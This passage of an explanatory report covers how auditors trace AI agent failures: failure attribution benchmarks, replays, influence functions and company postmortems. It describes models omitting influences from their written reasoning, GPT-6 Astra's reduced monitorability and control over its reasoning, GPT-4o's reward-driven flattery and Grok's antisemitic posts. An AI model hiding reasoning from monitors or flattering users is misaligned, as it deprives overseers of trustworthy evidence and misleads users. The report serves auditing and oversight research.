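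Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already caused incidents, including attacks on other people's computers, whose causes need to be investigated.

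One objection is that practical targets can crowd out basic discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee. But Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and Lindsey's team still studies how models represent and generalise what they learn. The tools for reading activations are also improving. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, which uses one fixed formula per layer to show which concepts a model is representing. In tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

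Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to start with the simplest method and try a complicated one only if that fails. In the refused applicant's case, the auditor should first reword the employer's letter and rerun the model. If the recommendation changes, she can patch activations between the two runs to find where they diverge. If no rewording changes it, a probe can show whether the activations distinguish letters that prove continuous employment from letters that don't. She would need a sparse or natural language autoencoder only if she had run out of ideas about what was wrong.

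## Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's work

Probes and patches examine a single run of a network, but an agent may run its language model dozens of times on one task, and several agents may share the work. If the lending agent sends a wrong refusal letter at step 40, an auditor has to find which of the 40 steps went wrong before she can ask why. Researchers call this failure attribution.

### The decisive step

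Write a failed trajectory as τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_T), where each s is one step and T is the number of steps. Let Z be 1 for a trajectory that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. To test step t, keep everything before it, replace s_t with a correct action and let the agents carry on from there. Call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : s_t is wrong and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

In words, it is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a team of agents that had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table containing one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, compared the rankings, and at step 19 the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

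The table from step 12 correctly put *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 Assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten. Step 19 only passed on the result. Changing "five" to "six" at step 19 would also have made the task succeed, but step 16 is decisive because it comes earlier.

The condition that s_t is wrong is important. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition that refers only to a "corrective action". On a loose reading, step 1 could then count as the faulty step in almost any failure, because better opening instructions can often rescue a run even when the original opening had nothing wrong with it.

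Sometimes no step fits the definition. Suppose the lending agent misreads a payslip at step 3 and applies an outdated policy at step 20, and either mistake is enough for a refusal. If the agent repeats the policy mistake after someone corrects its reading of the payslip, neither correction alone leads to success. The auditor should then report both errors.

### Searching the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which step was decisive. A model can also check the log step by step and stop at the first step it labels decisive, but a false alarm then ends the search before it reaches the real one. In a binary search, the model picks the half of the log that contains the decisive step, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

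All three can mistake a symptom for the cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The failed attempts to recover looked much worse than the click itself, which looked harmless.

Another approach is to run the same task many times and compare the failures with the successes. Software engineers have long done this with ordinary programs, and one of their standard formulas, called Ochiai, gives each action the score

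(failed runs with the action) / √(all failed runs × all runs with the action)

Suppose the lending agent handles one application ten times and wrongly refuses it in six of the runs:

| Action | Failed runs with it (of 6) | Successful runs with it (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first page of the payslip | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Looks up the policy | 6 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Drafts a refusal letter | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

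The refusal letter gets the highest score because it appears in every failure and no success, although it is the result of the error. The scores help the auditor list steps that may be faulty, but the auditor still has to separate causes from consequences.

A variant learns what normal steps look like and flags steps that differ. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trained such a detector, OAT, on 103 successful runs. When Jin and colleagues tested it on failures from other systems, it found the decisive step less than 10% of the time, so it may need successful runs from the same system.

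Mapping the dependencies between steps deals with symptoms more directly. In DeFA, a language model splits a long log into segments and reads each one in full alongside summaries of the others. It links each tool request to its result, and each piece of information to the later steps that used it. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each one got its information and what later steps did with it. In a final call, the model compares the suspicious steps and chooses one. In the film example, the links run from step 12 to 16 to 19, and the error enters between 12 and 16.

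The links seem to matter a lot. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final stage but kept the same list of suspected steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In about 17% of cases, though, the list didn't include the faulty step.

When an agent works through a fixed set of connected stages, an auditor can write rules for each stage. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, have a language model write these rules. For a travel planner, the rules require that the itinerary isn't empty, that it stays within the budget, and that the planner writes it only after the travel guide has finished. The software then checks the recorded run against the rules and ranks the stages, giving more weight to those that broke many rules or came early. The language model can write a wrong rule, which would mislead the search.

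### Scores on Who&When

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made it possible to compare such methods. It contains 184 failed trajectories in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-crafted team and average about 29. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* likewise reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate.

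Scores have since risen a lot, but the papers use different models and different parts of the benchmark. The cleanest comparison comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran several methods with the same model, GLM-5.2, on all 184 trajectories:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
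| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA finds the exact step nearly three times as often as a single reading of the whole log, but it is almost no more accurate when any answer within three steps counts as correct. That standard is easy to meet in a nine-step log, where the window can cover seven steps. Still, the jump from 17.9% to 46.7% in the first row suggests that the model often found the right part of the log but gave the wrong step number.

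Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without adding any information. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the automatically assembled teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. These results also suggest that some of the weaker models' apparent errors in diagnosis may have been errors in counting steps.

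These are the best comparable results for 2026, with a plain reading by Opus 5 for reference:

| Method | Exact step, automatic teams | Exact step, hand-crafted team | Exact step, all | Right agent, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 reads the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% | 39% | 62% |
| Bakish and colleagues' graph, with Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | 47% | 69% |
| DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 52.7% | 72.3% |
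| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% | not reported |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% | 57.6% |

The overall figures in the first two rows are weighted averages of the scores on the two parts. Bakish and colleagues withheld the correct answer to each task, and DeFA receives only the task and the trajectory, so the comparison between those rows is fair. DeFA's lead over the graph is about 11 trajectories, which could be partly luck. ReCast used a training set of 2,540 other trajectories. FAMAS, whose scores come from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), compares repeated runs of the same task. This extra evidence may explain why it does best on the long, hand-crafted runs, where reading the log is hardest.

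Measured accuracy can differ considerably on a smaller test set. Bakish and colleagues found that Opus 5, judging step by step, was right on 25.9% of the hand-crafted trajectories. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.7% for the same model and general method. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 hand-crafted trajectories, of which the model would have got 10 right, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 56%.

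Higher scores on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, also need careful interpretation. It contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting one error, so the location of each error is known. DeFA identified the exact faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other failures from the same benchmark. But *RecordRoute* (2026) found that always guessing the last step scores 49.4% on this benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the same guess scores only 12.1% on Who&When's hand-crafted trajectories. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than an agent's own.

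For a new agent, the results on long trajectories are probably the best guide. DeFA was correct on only 17.2% of the trajectories with 33 to 130 steps. The agents in Who&When also all ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than today's best models, and the newer models may make different mistakes.

### When experts name different steps

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested this assumption. Three experts independently read 289 failed trajectories and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

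From these shares we can work out how often one expert would agree with another. For every 100 marked steps, the experts made (16.2 × 3) + (27.8 × 2) + (56.1 × 1) = 160 marks. If we pick one of those marks and one of the other two experts at random, the chance that this expert also marked the step is

(16.2 × 3 + 27.8 × 1) / 160 ≈ 48%

The disagreements are often reasonable. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another finds it acceptable to start with code, so they blame different steps for the same failure.

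This limits how high accuracy scores can go. Suppose that in 60% of failures two steps are equally defensible and the answer key lists only one of them. A flawless auditor would match the key in all of the other 40% and in about half of the 60%, for a score of about 70%. DeFA's 52.7% may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks, though nobody knows what that score is for Who&When.

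In and colleagues go further and argue that the models were capable all along, and that earlier scores were low because of the benchmarks. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two of them might agree on the decisive step and differ only about lesser mistakes. The researchers also scored models on how well they ranked the marked steps, which is easier than naming one step exactly.

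The advice to use several different models is still sound, because combining one answer from each of three models matched the experts better than combining three answers from any single model. An auditor can first check a step that several models identify as faulty, then test the other steps they identified as alternatives.

### Changing a step and running the agent again

In DeFA's final stage, a language model judges whether a correction would have led to success, without making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this judgment isn't enough to establish a cause. Someone who reads only the logs of failed runs may blame a habit, such as skipping a final check, that also appears in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent to the moment before the suspect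 step, change only that step, and let the agent continue.

Because agents often behave differently from one run to the next, a single replay proves little. Suppose the auditor restores the lending agent to step 3 and runs it 20 times with the misread payslip and 20 times with the correct figure. It reaches the right decision in 3 of the first 20 runs and 17 of the second:

effect of the correction = 17/20 − 3/20 = 70 percentage points

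If correcting the suspected policy mistake at step 20 raises the success rate by only 5 points, the payslip was the main problem. Without the unchanged runs, the auditor couldn't tell how often the agent would have succeeded by luck.

Testing all 40 steps this way would take 1,600 runs, so it makes sense to search the log first and replay only the three or four steps most likely to be at fault. The replays also have to run on a closed copy of the lender's systems, or the agent will send the applicant another letter each time.

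A restored agent can behave differently from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. The five copies they restored from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place in the sequence. Saving the position as well removed all the differences.

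An auditor should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original log before she changes anything. The test shows that comparing copies only with each other can miss the problem, as can checking only the final result, which was the same in every run. Nobody has yet measured how much such differences matter when a language model makes the choices. An exact match may be impossible with a rented model, in which case the auditor can only check that the unchanged replays succeed about as often as the original system did.

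It also matters whether the auditor changes what the agent has read or what it has done. If the lending agent overwrote the applicant's income in the database at step 3, correcting the figure in its message history leaves the wrong figure in the database, so the agent faces a situation that could never have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, which tested coding agents on a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a clean copy of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

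Replays can also show why an error goes uncorrected. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or the model's stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. This suggests that an agent may leave its own misreading of a payslip uncorrected even if it would have corrected the same mistake in a clerk's note.

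Several research tools carry out such replays. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. Causal Agent Replay reruns an altered step many times and reports the range of outcomes, although its developer has tested it only on two artificial examples. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the tools they examined reports how closely its restored runs match the original.

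### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Like any explanation from a language model, this reasoning may leave out the factors that most influenced the decision, so it can't be assumed to show how the model reached it.

Researchers have planted a cause for a model's answer and checked whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

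Models trained to reason at length are more likely than other models to mention what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. An auditor who found no mention of a hint would therefore have had little reason to conclude that it played no part.

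A model's written reasoning can still be useful. If the lending agent writes "income is €4,200", the auditor can check that against the payslip in seconds. If the reasoning contains a plan to get around a rule, that is a good reason to investigate, even if the rest is unreliable. When the reasoning doesn't mention something, that is much weaker evidence about what the agent did.

This silence may become more common. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, monitors that saw everything did significantly worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade news site Forkast reports that a score for the model's control over what it writes in its reasoning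 rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Such control could help a model leave incriminating steps out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI still found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to try. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the written steps of a long calculation are still better evidence than a sentence or two written before a simple choice.

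A model can also leave out steps without hiding anything, as Lindsey's team at Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos 5.2. In the film example, the auditor could see that *Demon Slayer* was missing because Assistant had written down its comparison. If a newer model had gone straight from the table to "five", she could still have counted the films again and found the answer wrong. But she couldn't have told from the log which film the model had missed, or whether it had misread the table or miscounted.

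### When to read, replay or look inside

A log is enough to find the error when two things it records don't match, such as a payslip for €42,000 and a note of €4,200 one step later. The auditor can confirm the mismatch herself, so it doesn't matter much if the model that pointed it out is right only half the time. She may need a replay to prove that the error changed the decision, but she can correct the note without one.

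Letting the auditing model run code and tests can also help. *Verifying the Verifiers* tried this on failed software tasks to determine whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. It measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best automated judge reached 0.833 with human reviewers, who reached 0.929 among themselves. Running code did not help every model, and weaker models too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault.

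Replay is worth the expense when several steps could have caused the failure, when models or experts disagree about them, or when someone will lose money or a job because of the answer. It is also the best way to tell whether a failure was mostly due to chance. If the unchanged agent succeeds in 15 of 20 replays, the auditor should look for whatever makes it unreliable, which may not be a mistake at any particular step.

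Looking inside a model makes sense only after the auditor has found the faulty step, and only if the step's inputs were right and neither the model's written reasoning nor a few reruns with reworded inputs explain the wrong output. The auditor then needs the weights of the model that took the step and the exact input it received. If the model is rented, usually only the supplier can inspect it this way.

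The activations of a model reading an agent's log can also help find the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 7B, read logs from the automatically assembled teams, and it identified the right step at most 14.3% of the time. A linear probe on the same model's activations found the step in 47.6% of cases. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where errors in those logs tend to fall. It also can't show why the agent made its mistake, because the activations come from the model reading the log, not from the agent.

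## Finding the underlying cause and checking the repair

After finding the faulty step, an auditor still has to find out why it went wrong. If the lender only corrects the zero in one applicant's employment field, the next applicant who leaves that field empty will be refused for the same reason. The root cause is the flaw in the data, objective, code or instructions that produces the error, and removing it stops the error from recurring.

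### Testing rival explanations

Suppose false zeros start appearing in employment fields in the first week of March. That week the lender launched a new online form, updated its preparation program and began buying employment records from a new supplier. If the form is the cause, paper applications should have no false zeros. If the supplier is the cause, only people whose records came from that supplier should have them. If the program is the cause, they should appear in every kind of application. Sorting the affected cases takes an hour and may rule out one or two of these explanations.

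The auditor then needs to run 200 affected applications through a test copy of the system, with the old program restored and everything else unchanged. If the zeros disappear, she puts the new program back and checks that they return. Without this last step, she might conclude that restoring the old program removed the zeros when something else did, such as a correction the supplier made that afternoon.

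Checking the repair of an intermittent error takes many runs. If the error appeared in 10% of runs before the repair, then by the rule of three, about 30 clean runs afterward are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that it now occurs less often.

Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. For example, the new form might send an empty field where the old one sent "unknown", and the new program might turn empty fields into zeros. Undoing either change would stop the error, so each would look like the whole cause. The auditor has to run all four combinations of old and new form and program, as she did for the defaulter's income and postcode. Removing one of two independent faults may also fail to stop the error, as with the lending agent's misread payslip and outdated policy.

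### Influence functions

For an error that a model learned in training, the equivalent experiment is to remove the suspect training examples and train again. That is too expensive to repeat for every suspect in a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the test case and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target. The test-loss gradient, ∇L(z′), is the rate at which the test case's loss changes with each weight. ∇L(z) is the same for the training example, and shows which way that example pushed the weights during training. H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's push into a movement of the weights, which is small where the other examples strongly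 constrain a weight. The raised T means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Removing a training example z changes the loss on a target z′ by roughly the influence of z on z′ divided by the number of training examples. A positive influence means that removing z would raise the loss, so z helped the model produce the target. To trace a wrong output, the auditor can use that output as the target and look for the training examples with the highest influence.

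For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts the same number of missed payments for every borrower, and its loss is half the squared error. Its four training borrowers missed 1, 2, 3 and 10 payments, so it predicts the average, 4. A new borrower misses 2. The test gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, the gradient for the borrower who missed ten is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The influence is −12, so removing that borrower should change the test loss by −12/4 = −3. The actual change is −2, because the average falls to 2 and the loss falls from 2 to 0. The estimate is poor because one borrower in four is a large share of the data. With 400 borrowers in the same proportions, removing one of those who missed ten payments changes the loss by −0.030, which matches the formula.

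A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about two million terabytes at two bytes each. The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, and large networks usually stop before that. Researchers therefore use approximations. GradSim omits the Hessian and compares gradients directly, while K-FAC builds a simplified Hessian layer by layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended such approximations from models with 300 million weights to models with up to 52 billion.

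### How accurate influence scores are

One standard test is whether the scores predict the results of retraining. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and check whether the totals rank the models' outputs correctly (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the effect of changing the training data almost exactly, because it computes the exact influence function, but such methods are hard to apply to many outputs at once.

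Results on language models have been much weaker when approximations are used. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found poor performance in most settings. They blamed approximation errors and unfinished training. A deeper problem, they argued, is that a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked in *Under the Influence* (November 2026) whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained one small language model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without certain sentences, such as those containing words like "himself". They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences were very probably what had taught it. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences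 came from the removed set. The best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for "himself" and similar words, where a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, such as which country Paris is in, the best results were 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

Most of the top sentences for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, but they may still have contributed. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 facts that its text reasonably supported. The researchers removed the sentences that linked the names, and many that mentioned only one of them, but a retrained model still got about 400 of those facts right. So deleting the obvious source of a false belief may not remove the belief.

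Tracing a fact to its training documents is also harder when many documents contain it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact came from one document, but under 10% when it came from 50. The share found by a version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

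Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so the tokens the model learned best contribute little to the score. A token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of real facts, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK's corrected scores determined the ranking and by 8% when its original scores did, so the documents ranked highest by the corrected scores mattered more.

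Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image model small enough for exact calculation. They calculated the effect of taking one extra training step on an example, and the effect of giving the example slightly more weight and training to the end. Ranking the examples by each effect gave almost unrelated orders. The second effect is usually more relevant to a path audit, because the auditor wants to know what the model would have been like with different data.

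Even a useful influence score may not identify a cause. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four language models learn to decline questions that nobody can answer. They selected the 2.5% of training examples with the most extreme influence scores. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. Developers can thus use influence scores to find where new answers would help most. But if deleting the old answers doesn't stop an error, the developer hasn't shown that those answers caused it.

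### Searching the training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. The software sorts every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a typical answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. For instance, when OLMo's output included the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool displayed web pages with the same words.

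Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model might have produced the same words without it, and it may have learned a false claim from pages that worded it differently. Exact search also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code leaves only short matches that many files share, so OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

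Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely search it. Keyword search does well in these tests, so it seems sensible for an auditor with access to search first and score second.

### Three company investigations from 2025

Three companies published accounts of faults that reached the public in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers a period when its Claude models gave worse answers than usual. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Groks instructies* reproduces a statement in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained the behaviour of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

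| | Claude | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Poor answers, stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Flattery, and support for users' doubts, anger and impulses | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler |
| Delay in detection | About three weeks before an investigation began | Two to three days | Less than half a day |
| Main evidence | User reports, then a reproduction of one fault | Early use of the new model and a review of what had changed | Tests that removed instructions to find which ones mattered |
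| Stated cause | Software that runs the models | Reward signals in training | Old instructions that an update had added |
| Repair | Corrected routing, withdrawn code, an exact calculation | New instructions, then a return to the old model | Deletion of the added instructions |

Anthropic's faults took longest to find because three of them overlapped and the complaints seemed contradictory. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the error more common, and complaints jumped that day. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Undoing the change would probably have brought the share back to about 0.8%, which would have looked like a success but left the root cause, the routing error, in place.

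In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The following August they traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of precision. They corrected that and, assuming it was the only cause, removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking another of the faults, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens that occasionally returned completely wrong results.

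This fault appeared or vanished depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reproduced it in isolation and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too. This was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves open whether the fault ever affected that model.

OpenAI's evidence establishes less about the cause. Going back to the old GPT-4o stopped the flattery, so the cause lay somewhere in the update. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change looked beneficial separately, so testing them one at a time might not have revealed the problem. A full test would mean training a version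 of the model with every combination of changes, which for three changes is eight versions. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test.

In the same account, OpenAI acknowledges that it missed warnings. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. Users' approval is a poor test for flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

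xAI did the most direct experiment. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the company switched Grok off 16 hours later. Its staff removed instructions and watched the effect, and they blamed three lines in particular. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025), one told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. After deleting the added set, xAI replayed the threads that had set Grok off.

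Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction as a possible cause. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and xAI had made it public over the weekend of 4 July. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that the company removed that line too, on the night of the shutdown. Because both changes were undone at about the same time, we can't tell from Grok's later good behaviour which one caused the posts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston also called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok "easily falsified". xAI's tests may have separated the effects of the two sets of instructions, but it published only its conclusions. Figures for how often Grok produced such posts with each set present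 or absent would settle much of this.

### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had developed a harmless habit of filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and in 2026 the company investigated more thoroughly.

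One possible explanation was that the model had picked up an internet fashion, in which case the word should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. Instead, 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses that used an optional "Nerdy" personality. By these figures, a Nerdy response contained "goblin" about 78 times as often as any other response:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained some of the difference. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

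The goblins in ordinary conversations still needed explaining. During training, goblin mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit seems to have spread from one setting to the other. OpenAI also found many goblins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5. Some of a model's outputs become training examples for later models, which can keep a habit going after the original reward has disappeared.

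OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used them even more, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against the words to Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets anyone remove the instruction.

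This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit. Showing that the reward was the root cause would take two otherwise identical training runs, one with the reward and one without, and OpenAI doesn't describe such a comparison. The instruction in Codex only suppresses the habit, which remains in GPT-5.5's weights.

### Checking the repair

The auditor first reruns the original case, several times if the system's answers vary, to check that the repair corrects it. She then tries similar inputs, because a fix that works only on the original one will fail for other applicants. For the zero in the employment field, these inputs would include a field containing only a space, one that reads "n/a", and a new job for which zero years is correct.

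Testing a repair on cases the system used to get right is as important as testing it on cases the system got wrong. Suppose the lender has 1,000 stored decisions that staff have checked by hand, 60 of them wrong. The programmers change the preparation program so that it fills an empty employment field with the average, five years, instead of zero. This corrects 20 wrong refusals of people whose records had failed to load, but it creates 25 wrong approvals of people who left the field empty because they had no job.

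| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 60 known errors | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong among the 940 correct decisions | 0 | 25 |
| Total wrong | 60 | 65 |

If the lender had rerun only the known errors, it would have reported that the fix removed a third of them. The rise from 60 to 65 errors isn't strong evidence that the fix does harm overall, because a change equally likely to help or hurt each affected case would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time. Tracing the 25 new errors is more informative, since they all have the same cause. The programmers can then make the program send cases with empty fields to a clerk. This corrects the 20 old errors without creating the 25 new ones, and takes a few minutes per case.

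The counts also give every error the same weight. A wrong refusal hurts an applicant, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and can leave a borrower with a debt she can't pay. Before the test, the lender should decide how many wrong refusals it would accept to avoid one wrong approval.

Some test cases should be ones nobody used to design the fix. Basu and colleagues did not take this precaution in their medical study. Engineers should also keep old failures in the test set permanently and rerun them whenever they remove an earlier fix, as Anthropic's experience with its workaround suggests.

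Stored cases can't cover everything, so the lender should release the repair to a small share of applicants first and keep the old version ready. If the fault used to affect 1 decision in 1,000, the lender needs about 3,000 live decisions without a recurrence, by the rule of three, or three weeks of full use. Someone also has to look for the specific fault, because general tests can miss it. Anthropic's general tests missed the damage to Claude because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company has since added checks for unexpected characters and begun running quality tests on its live systems.

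A repair doesn't help the people the fault has already harmed. The lender should run the corrected program on every application since the fault began and reopen the ones where the decision changes.

### Telling other people

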